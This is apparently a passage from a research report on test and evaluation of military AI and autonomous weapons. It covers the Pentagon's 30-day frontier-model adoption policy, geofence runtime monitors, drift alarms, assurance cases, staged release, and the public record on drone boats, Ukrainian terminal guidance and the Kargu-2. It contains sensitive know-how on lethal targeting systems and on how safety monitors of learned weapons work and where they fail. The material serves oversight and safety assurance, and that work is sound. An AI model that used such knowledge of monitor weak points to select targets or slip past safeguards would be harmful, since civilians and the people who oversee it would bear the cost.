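The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which also created the board that can waive test requirements, calls for adopting frontier models within 30 days of release. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. According to War on the Rocks, the strategy left the details to later guidance. The munition's recogniser would probably not be a frontier model, but its commanders might use one to propose search areas. US Central Command used one, Claude, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the 38-day Operation Epic Fury.

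Thirty days is enough only if most of the evidence about the old model applies to the new one, or if testers can replace that evidence within a month. It is doubtful that most of the evidence still applies, since a new model may differ from its predecessor more than a retrained recogniser does. Whether testers can replace it in time depends on how the model is used. Computers can put thousands of questions to a model in a day, but experts need much longer to judge thousands of proposed attack plans. For comparison, 30 days of live trials with the munition at ten sorties a day could at best rule out a wrongful-strike rate of 1 in 100.

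Advocates of rapid deployment argue that an unused model gives no military advantage. Aaron Estes, an executive at the security company Binary Defense and a former defence official, argues in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that once rival models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and connects them to command systems and operational data. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, suggests placing Pentagon liaisons inside AI companies and giving the Pentagon a period of exclusive access to some models before their public release. That could give testers a useful head start. He also wants to refine the models rapidly with fresh field data, with automated safety limits in place, but each refinement would need its own regression test.

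Critics doubt that the Pentagon has enough testers. GAO found that the office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). War on the Rocks criticizes the department for relying on vendors' benchmarks and argues that rushed evaluation may defeat its own purpose, because operators will bypass a model whose failures nobody has identified. A Senate bill would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*), which could help if companies had to report what changed between versions.

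The critics have the stronger case where a model helps to choose targets. Early adoption risks much less where a model drafts routine documents that someone will check. Commanders could also use the 30 days to run a new model in the background on real inputs and send its answers only to testers. This would start the practical work early without letting an untested model influence an attack.

### The counter-drone memorandum

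Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of September 2026 is more careful, because it makes the reuse of test results and safety reviews depend on how similar the new case is to the old one. According to the Pentagon's release, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, an earlier safety review still counts if the equipment, its configuration and its use are the same and no material change adds a new risk. Hegseth issued a corrected copy dated 5 November, but the rules on test evidence appear to stand, because the changes reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) concern which lawyers coordinate the reviews and where completed reviews go.

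Supporters of the memorandum point out that delay is also dangerous, because drones could reach a base while it waits six months for a jammer. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) quotes a spokesman for the joint counter-drone task force who praised the memorandum for "treating administrative delay as risk". The task force will also keep a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments, and ExecutiveGov reports that it adopted standard testing guidelines in March. Both should make it easier to see whether an earlier test matches a new request. The release adds that the memorandum does not authorise any compromise of public safety.

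The difficulty is deciding what counts as a material change. Suppose a jammer passes its tests at a desert base and the army moves it to a port. The equipment, settings and stated purpose of stopping small drones stay the same, but the port has more radio traffic, and medical helicopters fly over it. An enemy could also make the old results obsolete by switching to drones that navigate by camera and need no radio link. Officials who look for changes only in their own equipment would miss both problems.

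An incident from before the memorandum shows why a new user and location can matter. In February 2026, US border officers at Fort Bliss in Texas used a laser on loan from the Pentagon to shoot at what they took for drug cartels' drones. *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, says the targets were metallic party balloons. The officers had not coordinated with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then temporarily closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. The columnist expected more such incidents. Evidence that the laser could destroy a drone did not show that these officers would identify one correctly or keep airliners clear.

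A November agreement between five federal departments addresses part of this problem. Airforce Technology's *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats* reports that the FAA will help assess the safety risks of proposed systems and the agencies will share test data. But incentives within the Pentagon remain lopsided. An official who denies a request must give written reasons to the task force, while the Pentagon's release mentions no such duty for one who approves a request using an old test done elsewhere. Requiring approvers to list the differences between the tested use and the new one would take little time and expose weak comparisons.

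### Runtime assurance: a geofence example

Runtime assurance makes some safety results less dependent on the latest software. Engineers add a simple monitor to a complex system and verify the monitor separately. It takes control when the system is about to cross a safety limit, such as a geofence, which is a boundary on a map that a munition must not cross.

The monitor reads the munition's position, speed and heading ten times a second. It has to act while there is still room to turn. If the munition is flying straight at the boundary in still air, the distance it needs is roughly

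d = vτ + v² / (g tan φ) + e

where v is its speed, τ the delay before it starts to turn, g the acceleration due to gravity, φ the angle at which it banks, and e the possible error in its position. The middle term is the radius of the turn. At 30 metres per second, with a delay of half a second, a 45-degree bank and a position error of 20 metres, d is 15 + 92 + 20, or 127 metres. A tailwind of 10 metres per second raises it to about 185 metres, so engineers might set the switching condition at 200 metres from the boundary.

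When the munition comes that close, a fallback controller takes over. It disarms the warhead, turns the munition towards the centre of the search area and makes it circle. The main software regains control only once the munition is 400 metres inside the boundary, so that control doesn't switch back and forth near the limit. In a search area two kilometres square, a 200-metre margin along the edges takes up 36% of the ground. The munition could still photograph that strip, but attacking a tank in it would require a separate rule based on the predicted point of impact.

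Since the monitor has few inputs and fixed rules, engineers can check it much more thoroughly than a neural network. Its operation does not depend on why the munition is flying towards the boundary, so the evidence for it also remains valid after the recogniser is retrained, as long as the airframe, navigation unit and monitor stay the same.

A check on the munition's position can't prevent an attack on the wrong target inside the boundary. If the munition dives at a bus in the middle of the search area, it still passes the check. Engineers could add a second recogniser to check each target, but that would also be a complex learned component, and if both recognisers learned from the same pictures, they would tend to make the same mistakes.

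The geofence also fails if false navigation signals give the monitor the wrong position for the munition, or if the operator enters the wrong boundary. A fallback works only if the munition can still reach a safe state. In the last three seconds of a dive, when the munition can no longer pull out, no controller can stop it from hitting the ground, although disarming the warhead might still reduce the harm. The guidebook acknowledges that defining safety limits with many dimensions and checking them in real time is a significant challenge.

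### Logs, drift alarms and incident reports

According to the guidebook, future autonomous systems will need testing even after they enter service. It recommends continuous monitoring, regular trials in realistic scenarios and further attacks by red teams.

Monitoring starts with logs. The munition destroys itself when it attacks, so it has to transmit its images, position, decisions and software version before impact. The army also needs the right to use those data. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon often can't train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts with vendors don't give it the rights.

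A drift alarm warns that a measure has moved away from its value in the trials, which may be a sign of distribution shift. Suppose operators aborted 2% of attacks in the trials, and units now carry out 200 attacks a week. If the abort rate stayed at 2%, they should expect about four aborts a week, and an alarm set at ten would go off in fewer than one week in 100. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the alarm would have about a 28% chance of going off each week, so it would take between three and four weeks on average, or about 700 attacks, to go off. Lowering the threshold would make the alarm faster but produce more false warnings.

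Wrongful strikes are too rare for this method. If their rate doubled from 1 to 2 in 1,000, units that recognised every one would still see only one every two and a half weeks, instead of one every five weeks. Analysts therefore have to watch more frequent signs of trouble, such as aborts, low confidence scores and sudden changes of target. These signs are ambiguous. Aborts, for example, may rise because the munition has got worse or because operators have become more careful. Commanders should decide beforehand how to respond to an alarm, for instance by suspending attacks near farmland until testers have investigated.

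Incident reports should cover what the logs don't record, such as what the crew expected and what they saw from the ground. They should also include near misses, such as a dive at an ambulance that an operator stopped in time. The number of reports may fall because the munition has improved, or because crews are tired of paperwork or afraid of blame. Analysts can check by comparing the reports with the logs. If the logs show 40 aborted dives and crews reported eight, four-fifths went unreported.

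### Why combat data mislead

Combat tests a weapon against real enemies and in real conditions, but the records are incomplete, usually in ways that make the weapon look better than it is. Suppose an army launches 1,000 munitions. Six hundred transmit until impact, and 480 of those hit a correct target, a success rate of 80%. The other 400 lose their radio links and leave no record of what they hit. If all 400 hit a correct target, the true rate would be 88%, and if none did, it would be 48%. The unrecorded munitions probably did worse than the recorded ones, because the jamming that cuts the link may also disrupt navigation.

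The gap is even more serious for wrongful strikes. If analysts find three in the 600 recorded flights, the total for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 3 to 403. Nobody would expect 403, but the records alone can't rule it out.

Crews also tend to keep and share films of their successes. If half of all attacks succeed, and crews save 90% of the films of successes but only 20% of the films of failures, about 82% of the saved films will show a success. Commanders add another bias by sending the munition where they expect it to work, so a good record over open desert may include almost no evidence about farmland.

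These biases can get into the next version of the software. If the munition destroys a bus and logs it as a troop carrier, engineers who retrain on that label will teach the recogniser to repeat the mistake with more confidence. People need to check the labels against other evidence and leave out those they can't confirm.

An army can improve its records by logging every launch before take-off, so that lost munitions are still counted. It can also choose a random sample of launches in advance and send a separate drone to film what each munition does. Films of a hundred randomly chosen launches, including failures, would give a better estimate of the success rate than thousands of films that crews chose to keep. Some observation drones will also be lost, and analysts should report the results of those launches as unknown.

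## Combining the evidence into a decision to field

Before an army fields the example munition, someone has to judge whether the trial results, simulations, red-team reports and operator tests together justify doing so. Specialists can each approve their own part of a system and still miss a danger that none of them checks for. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that a safety board might check a robot's mechanical parts and security testers its ordinary software, while neither asks whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously. An assurance case is meant to close such gaps. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment.

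### What an assurance case contains

Engineers introduced structured safety cases in the 1970s, and in the 1990s they began to lay out the argument itself in a standard form, usually as a tree. It has five ingredients:

- A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false.
- Evidence is what people observed, such as the results of 3,000 sorties.
- An argument explains why that evidence supports the claim.
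- Assumptions are conditions that the argument needs but doesn't prove, such as that the factory copies match the ones in the trial.
- Defeaters are doubts that would overturn the case if they turned out to be right.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak or doesn't bear on the claim, for instance because testers flew an older version of the software. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as footage of the munition diving at a bus.

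People tend to neglect the argument. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see whether they would work for AI agents that plan and act over many steps. It concluded that the argument was the weakest part, because a programme can complete every required test without showing that the system will behave the same way in service. The review excludes simpler learned systems like the munition's recogniser, but testing those systems can leave the same gap. For example, three thousand sorties over desert, though good evidence, don't support any claim about farmland.

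Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure of its weight is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true. The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the claim is that the munition makes a wrongful strike on 1 sortie in 10,000, and the alternative is 1 in 1,000. Thirty clean sorties score only 0.01, because a bad munition would almost certainly have produced them too. A run of 2,995 clean sorties scores 0.87. Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend calculating such numbers in most cases, since people can seldom estimate the probabilities well, but they think that asking the question informally exposes a lot of weak evidence.

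### A fragment for the example munition

Suppose the army wants to show that the munition does not strike what it should not. It might start from this claim: in open desert by day, with no more than single civilian vehicles about, a munition with a trained operator makes a wrongful strike on fewer than 1 in 2,000 sorties. With invented evidence, the case might have these branches:

| Branch | What has to be true | Evidence | Main doubt |
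|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Without the operator, the rate is below 1 in 1,000 in the test conditions | 2,995 unarmed sorties with no wrongful attack | Sorties on the same day may not be independent |
| Coverage | The tests included the conditions in the claim | A plan covering every pair of conditions, and a comparison with images from the region | A factor that nobody listed |
| Simulation | Scenes too rare or dangerous to stage add no new kind of error | Simulated sorties that correctly predicted live results | The live flights may not have checked those scenes |
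| Operational trials | Heat, dust and battle add no new kind of error | 96 sorties by ordinary soldiers against a free opposing force | Too few sorties to reveal a rare problem |
| Red-teaming (weakest link) | An enemy can't easily cause wrongful attacks | A campaign that found no serious weakness, by a team that found half of the planted ones | The team may have missed a serious one |
| Operator tests | Operators stop at least half of the wrongful attacks | Catch rates measured with rare errors | Operators may grow less watchful over months |
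| Monitoring | The army will notice if any of this changes | Logs, drift alarms and films of randomly chosen launches | Jamming may cut off the records |

Multiplication connects the first and sixth rows. If the munition begins a wrongful attack on fewer than 1 in 1,000 sorties and the operator stops at least half of those attacks, fewer than 1 in 2,000 sorties end in a wrongful strike. The other rows are meant to justify using those two figures outside the tests. A full case would have another branch for the boundary of the search area, where a separately verified geofence monitor provides much firmer evidence.

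Red-teaming is the weakest branch. If a serious weakness was 80% likely beforehand, it is still 67% likely after this campaign, so confidence in that branch is only 33%. The top claim needs every branch to hold, so confidence in it can't exceed 33% either. Flying another 10,000 sorties would not raise that limit. Even with 95% confidence in each of the seven branches, confidence that they all hold could be as low as 65%.

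The army could spend its remaining test budget on better attacks. It could also narrow the claim to enemies who have never captured a munition. That claim would be easier to support, but it would no longer apply once an enemy recovered a dud. Kapusta and colleagues propose a far broader top-level claim for military AI, that within its defined scope a system will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle". Richard and colleagues found that existing test methods for AI agents can't support broad claims about a whole system, though they may support narrow ones. A broad claim can still be useful as a heading, as long as officials approve only the narrow claims beneath it.

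### AMLAS, a method for learned components

Most of the difficulty in the munition's case comes from its recogniser. The best-known method for building a safety case around such a component is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out at the University of York in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages, and engineers can return to an earlier one when a later one reveals a problem. For the munition, they would go roughly like this:

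1. Scoping. Engineers take a safety requirement for the whole munition and work out the recogniser's share of it, allowing for other safeguards such as the operator.
2. Requirements. They turn that share into something measurable, such as the highest acceptable rate of labelling a bus as a troop carrier at two kilometres.
3. Data. They specify which images they need for training and testing, collect them, and justify any gaps.
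4. Learning. They train the model and record the reasons for their choices.
5. Verification. Testers independent of the developers check the model on images that the developers have not used.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the model on the munition's own computer, test it again and arrange monitoring in service.

Each stage of the process includes a template argument with blanks to fill in. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, a safety case for a car's pedestrian braking system, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces.

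The later stages catch problems that a single accuracy score would not show. In an example from *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), testers increase artificial fog until a road-sign detector no longer meets its requirement, then compare that level with the fog it will encounter on the road. Testers of the munition could do the same with blowing dust. In the deployment stage, the model may need to be compressed to run on a small onboard computer. Compression can make the model less accurate, so testers have to repeat the verification on that computer.

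AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input, so someone must first answer the hardest question, which is how many wrongful strikes are tolerable. It also covers only the learned component, and mainly models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how to set precise safety measures for a model or justify a dataset as safe enough. In a trial of software for diagnosing prostate cancer, doctors ran into hazards that the original analysis had missed, and the engineers had to revisit the analysis.

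Little has been published on military use of AMLAS. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends it, and Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS supported guidance from Dstl, the British defence laboratory. The three worked examples on the University of York's AMLAS page concern wildfire detection, pedestrian braking and treatment for sepsis. The closest public example of military use is a framework for naval cameras, which Murali, a safety engineer at Thales UK, described in an April 2026 talk, *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*. The framework follows AMLAS and becomes stricter as the system acts with less human control. The published summary of the talk contains no results. No complete AMLAS case for a weapon appears to be public.

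### The Nimrod safety case

The main criticism of assurance cases is that they encourage their authors to argue for a conclusion they have already reached. The British military learned this from the Nimrod, a 1960s reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, after Nimrod XV230 refuelled in the air over Afghanistan, leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

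BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the research company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". According to extracts from the review in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

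Haddon-Cave (2017) gave more details about the Nimrod safety case in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The case left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing it, and few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation. Haddon-Cave also warned that the diagrams engineers use to display these arguments can easily become self-fulfilling prophecies when they start from the goal of proving a system safe.

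The munition's programme could go wrong in the same way. If an earlier model caused no known trouble in service, the makers might assume the new one is safe too, and build their case from the favourable results.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. He believed that a careful one would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident, and he recommended shorter cases that the services write themselves, with help from the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases". According to the UK MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name. It set up an independent Military Aviation Authority in April 2010.

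A better safety case could plausibly have saved the Nimrod, but nobody can test that. Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite studies that found little evidence of how well safety cases work as a tool for regulators. An assurance case is therefore best seen as a way to lay out reasoning so that others can challenge it, and it helps only if someone challenges it.

### Independent challenge, counter-cases and stated confidence

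Independent review is not a sufficient remedy by itself, since the Nimrod had an independent adviser. For the munition, reviewers would need access to the raw data, the power to refuse approval, and an employer that doesn't profit from a favourable answer. They should also start early. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that outside reviewers are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end, when changing the design is expensive.

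Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest writing a counter-case, an argument for the opposite of the top claim. A second team would try to show that the munition makes a wrongful strike on more than 1 in 2,000 sorties. It would use the same evidence but emphasise other parts, such as the dives that operators had to abort, the sorties flown in the same morning's weather and the planted weaknesses that the red team missed. If officials find the two cases about equally convincing, the evidence hasn't settled the question.

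The third remedy is to state how much confidence the case deserves, but people disagree about how to do this. One proposal, described in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), is to report the share of listed doubts that have been resolved. A team that has resolved 18 of 20 doubts would report 90%. If it then added 80 trivial doubts and resolved them all, it would report 98%, even though the same two serious doubts remained. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns against such "confidence-inflating" entries and recommends recording how serious each doubt is and, if it was dismissed, why.

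*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* sets a stricter rule, under which an unresolved doubt leaves the claim it affects, and every claim above it, unsupported. This prevents many easy answers from outweighing one hard question. Taken literally, however, the rule would block every weapon, because a critic can always raise another doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some doubts will remain, as long as people have examined each one and made a conscious decision about it. Their rule seems better for a weapon, because officials learn more from reading "the red team probably missed something, and we accept that for use in empty desert" than from a score of 90%.

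### The cost of delay and the cost of failure

Even an honest case isn't enough to decide whether to field the munition, because the official who decides must also consider what will happen to soldiers who go without it. Pete Hegseth has made this argument publicly. Military Times reported that he said in November 2025 that "speed to delivery is now our organizing principle", and KJZZ reported that he said in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

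Ukraine provides the best support for his view. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) cites reports that drones there use basic autonomy for guidance. Such software can keep a drone on its target after jamming cuts the pilot's link. A unit that waits six months for a test report must meanwhile fly drones that the enemy can jam, and by then the enemy may have new jammers. A country under invasion may have to choose between an imperfect weapon and none. The argument is weaker for a country at peace, and for a weapon that will fly near towns.

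However, an untested weapon may fail when troops depend on it. The US Navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which it had hardly ever fired with a live warhead. The torpedo ran too deep and its detonators often failed, and the Navy took until late 1943 to correct the main faults. Meanwhile, submarine crews risked their lives in attacks that failed because of these faults. Fielding the torpedo early did not reduce the risk in combat, because crews had to discover its faults while fighting.

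### Whether another month of testing is worth it

A small calculation helps to show when each side is right. All its numbers are hypothetical. Let q be the chance that the munition has a serious flaw, d the chance that another month of testing would find it, L the number of deaths the flaw would cause before the army noticed and withdrew the munition, and B the number of lives a sound munition would save each month. Another month of testing is worth the delay if

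q × d × L > (1 − q) × B

The left side is the expected number of deaths that testing prevents, and the right side is the expected number of lives lost by waiting. Suppose d is 70% and L is 60.

| Hypothetical situation | q | B | Deaths prevented by testing | Lives lost by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older munitions work nearly as well | 20% | 1 | 8.4 | 0.8 | Test |
| The enemy often jams older munitions | 20% | 10 | 8.4 | 8.0 | Almost equal |
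| The army has almost nothing else | 20% | 30 | 8.4 | 24.0 | Field |
| The enemy often jams older munitions, after one clean month of tests | 7% | 10 | 2.9 | 9.3 | Field |

Whether to wait depends heavily on what soldiers would use instead, so the same test results might justify fielding the munition in Ukraine but not elsewhere. It depends just as much on how well testers use the extra month. If they only repeat old trials and have a 20% chance of finding the flaw, they prevent 2.4 expected deaths. Waiting leads to 8 expected deaths in the second situation, so there the army would do better to field the munition or plan a better test. False alarms add to the deaths from waiting. If testing wrongly rejects 10% of sound munitions and delays each by two more months, the 8 deaths rise to 9.6.

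The formula counts all deaths alike, although most of the people saved would be the army's own soldiers and many of those killed would be civilians. The law doesn't allow a commander to simply subtract one from the other, and a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from fighters is unlawful however many soldiers it saves. Someone who wants the munition will tend to choose a small q and a large B, so officials should be suspicious of their own inputs, though writing them down at least lets a reviewer dispute them.

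An army can also make testing faster. CNAS recommends that programmes, testers and operators discuss early what to measure. It also recommends range safety rules suited to machines with nobody on board, since their crashes threaten fewer lives. Kapusta and colleagues expect clear, consistent requirements to speed up fielding, because developers would know from the start what evidence they need. This is reasonable, but they offer no measurements to support it.

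### Staged release

An army can usually field a weapon in some places while still testing it for others. Suppose that, in the second situation above, use in open desert without civilian traffic would provide 60% of the munition's benefit but only 5% of the deaths from a flaw. If the army fields it there immediately and spends the month testing it for other places, the delay causes 3.2 deaths instead of 8, while testing still prevents about 8. Compared with fielding it everywhere immediately, this saves about 4.8 lives, while keeping it in storage during the test saves 0.4.

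In a staged release, the army begins with narrow permissions, much like those in task-based certification, and widens them as evidence arrives:

| Stage | Permitted use | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search and report, with no attacks | About 3,000 independent sorties over civilian traffic without a wrong decision to attack |
| 2 | Attack in open desert by day with no civilian traffic, one operator for each munition | Reliable aborts under jamming, and a red-team campaign using captured-style copies |
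| 3 | Attack in open desert by day with single civilian vehicles about | Films of randomly chosen launches, and stable catch rates among operators |
| 4 | Attack over farmland | New trials over farmland, since the desert results don't carry over |

The first stage provides evidence about civilian vehicles before the munition attacks anything. The munition's software can record which vehicles it would have attacked, and a second drone or a ground team can check what they were. The army can also use the munition for scouting during this stage.

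Commanders need to write the conditions for withdrawal before the first launch. One rule might be to suspend attacks after any confirmed wrongful strike. At 1,000 sorties a month, a good munition that makes one wrongful strike per 10,000 sorties would trigger the rule in about one month in ten, so a suspension should lead to an investigation and not automatically to a permanent ban. A bad munition that makes one per 500 sorties would trigger it within a month 86% of the time, but only 49% of the time if units recognise just one wrongful strike in three.

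The rule therefore depends on the quality of the monitoring, and some programmes haven't settled their monitoring plans yet. KJZZ reported that in GAO's survey of ten Pentagon AI projects, three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, but an army that can't promise monitoring has no sound basis for a staged release.

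Richard and colleagues suggest assigning an owner and an expiry condition to each doubt that no test can settle. For the munition, permission to attack might lapse six months after the last red-team campaign, after any change to the recogniser, or when the enemy captures a working copy. Someone then has to argue for keeping the munition in use. Without an expiry condition, someone would have to argue for taking it away from soldiers who have come to rely on it, which is much harder in the middle of a war.

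## What is publicly known about systems already in use

No armed force appears to have published enough evidence about an autonomous weapon in service for outsiders to judge whether fielding it was justified. The public record is mostly press reports, manufacturers' claims, a few percentages from combat and one much-quoted paragraph by United Nations investigators. Most of the systems it covers choose their own route or follow a target that a person has picked, though in one disputed case a weapon may have picked its own target.

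| System | Claim | Who tested or observed it | Published numbers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy drone boats | They can travel and work in groups without crews | The Navy, with the makers | More than a dozen boats stopped in one exercise; two accidents in other tests | Running hours, commands sent, results by software version |
| Altius loitering munition in Ukraine | It can strike distant targets | Ukraine's security service, in combat | None | Launches, hits, causes of crashes |
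| Small Ukrainian attack drones with terminal guidance | Hit rates rise from 10–20% to 70–80% | Units and makers, mostly in combat | Only the percentages | Number of launches, strength of jamming, wrongful strikes |
| Kargu-2 attack drone in Libya | It attacked without a link to its operator | UN investigators, afterwards | None | Any record of how it chose targets |
| MQ-25 carrier-based tanker | It can refuel aircraft without a pilot on board | The Navy and Boeing | No results from full operational trials by the end of fiscal 2025 | Performance with ordinary crews at sea |

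### The US Navy's drone boats

The Navy is buying small uncrewed boats to scout and patrol in groups. One company may build the hull and another the software that controls the boat. Several tests off California went wrong in 2025.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen boats running Anduril's Lattice software had rejected commands during an exercise in May and idled as a safety measure. This reportedly left them drifting where other vessels could hit them. Sailors warned afterwards that such failures could cost lives.

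That August, Reuters described two more accidents. In one, a support boat was towing a drone boat from BlackSea Technologies when the drone boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water. In the other, in July, a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix the software, a second drone boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed in the water. BlackSea had built one of the two drone boats, and a company called Saronic had built the other.

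Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment to Reuters. A person familiar with the tests blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another company's software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris defended the safety of its product. Anduril said its own setbacks were typical of weapons development and did not indicate fundamental flaws.

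Anduril's reply is reasonable, since tests are meant to find faults. But it would be much stronger if the company gave the number of failures per running hour for each software version, because a falling rate would show that engineers were learning from the failures. Neither the Navy nor the makers have published these figures. The number of boats that stopped is also hard to interpret, because if a dozen boats stop on the same day from the same software fault, that is closer to one failure than to twelve.

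The accidents suggest that testers have to check a fallback such as idling in the surroundings where the system will use it, because idling may be safe in open water but not in front of another vessel. They also suggest that the Navy needs test results for complete boats, because each company can defend its own part while nobody is responsible for how the parts work together.

These tests provide no evidence about choosing targets, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover unarmed boats.

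### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use small attack drones that a pilot steers through a video link. As the drone descends towards its target, hills, buildings or jamming often cut the link. Terminal guidance software handles this last stretch. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software compares successive images to keep the drone pointed at it, even if the link fails. Because a person has picked the target, such a drone normally counts as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions.

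The most widely quoted results come from Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the think tank CSIS published in March 2025. According to Bondar, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%, and units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The second claim adds little independent support to the first, because a unit would need about eight drones on average if each had a 12% chance of hitting, and between one and two if each had a 75% chance.

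Estimates of the hit rate without guidance vary widely. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, wrote in February 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their target. Max Makarchuk of Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology agency, told Reuters in 2024 that most units hit with 30–50% of their drones and new pilots with as few as 10%. He predicted that drones with AI would hit about 80% of the time. Depending on the baseline, guidance could multiply the hit rate by anything from 1.6 to 8.

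Part of the disagreement probably comes from what people count. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who flew attack drones in Ukraine, wrote in a June 2025 essay that 43% of his team's sorties hit the intended target. The rate fell to between 20% and 30% when he included missions the team had to decline because of weather, technical faults or jamming. A commander who wants to know how often a request for a strike will succeed needs the lower figure.

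The same choice can affect claims about guidance. In an invented example, a unit launches 100 drones without guidance. Of these, 15 break down, 25 lose their link before the pilot can mark a target, 40 lose it after the pilot has marked one, and 20 hit. Guidance can help only those 40. If it lets 30 of them hit, the total rises to 50. The maker could truthfully report an 83% hit rate among the 60 drones whose pilots had marked a target, while the unit would see a rate of 50% among all the drones it launched.

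Recording the conditions of each flight matters as much as counting the results. Jamming affects a drone that has already locked on very differently from one that meets the jammer a kilometre earlier. Units also choose which drones to send, which can skew a simple comparison. Guidance will look worse than it is if units save guided drones for heavily jammed areas, and better than it is if they give them to their best pilots.

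Ukrainian units could settle much of this quickly by switching the guidance on or off at random before each launch and recording every result, including the drones that never arrive. If the true hit rates were 20% without guidance and 40% with it, about 80 launches of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Commanders might object to switching off a useful aid in combat, but they could reasonably limit the experiment to less important targets, or to a period when there are too few guidance kits for every drone.

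None of these percentages include wrongful strikes. Terminal guidance may make some of them harder to prevent, because a pilot who has lost the link can't call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. The software might also switch its lock from one vehicle to another.

There is less public evidence about larger munitions. According to the Wall Street Journal, soldiers in Ukraine's security service found that Anduril's Altius munitions crashed or missed, and they stopped using them in 2024. The judgment of experienced users deserves weight, but without the number of launches or the causes of the crashes, nobody can tell whether the problem was bad design, poor training, a bad batch or Russian jamming. The evidence on Russia's Lancet is instead skewed toward successes. The pro-Russian website LostArmour collects films of its strikes, and some display a message that the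 munition has locked on to its target. These films confirm that the function exists, but not how often it works, because some flights were never published.

Production figures can't fill these gaps. The software company Auterion announced in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. Large orders suggest that buyers find the kits useful, but a country with few alternatives might also buy kits that help only slightly.

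### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on fighting in Libya a year earlier, in which Tripoli government forces pursued commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and attacked the retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

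The panel's text doesn't establish that this was the first time a machine had hunted people by itself, though many news stories said it was. The text lists several types of weapon that were used but doesn't specify which made which attack. "Programmed to attack" without a link to the operator could describe a function the drone had rather than one its operators used that day. The panel also didn't identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 operating autonomously.

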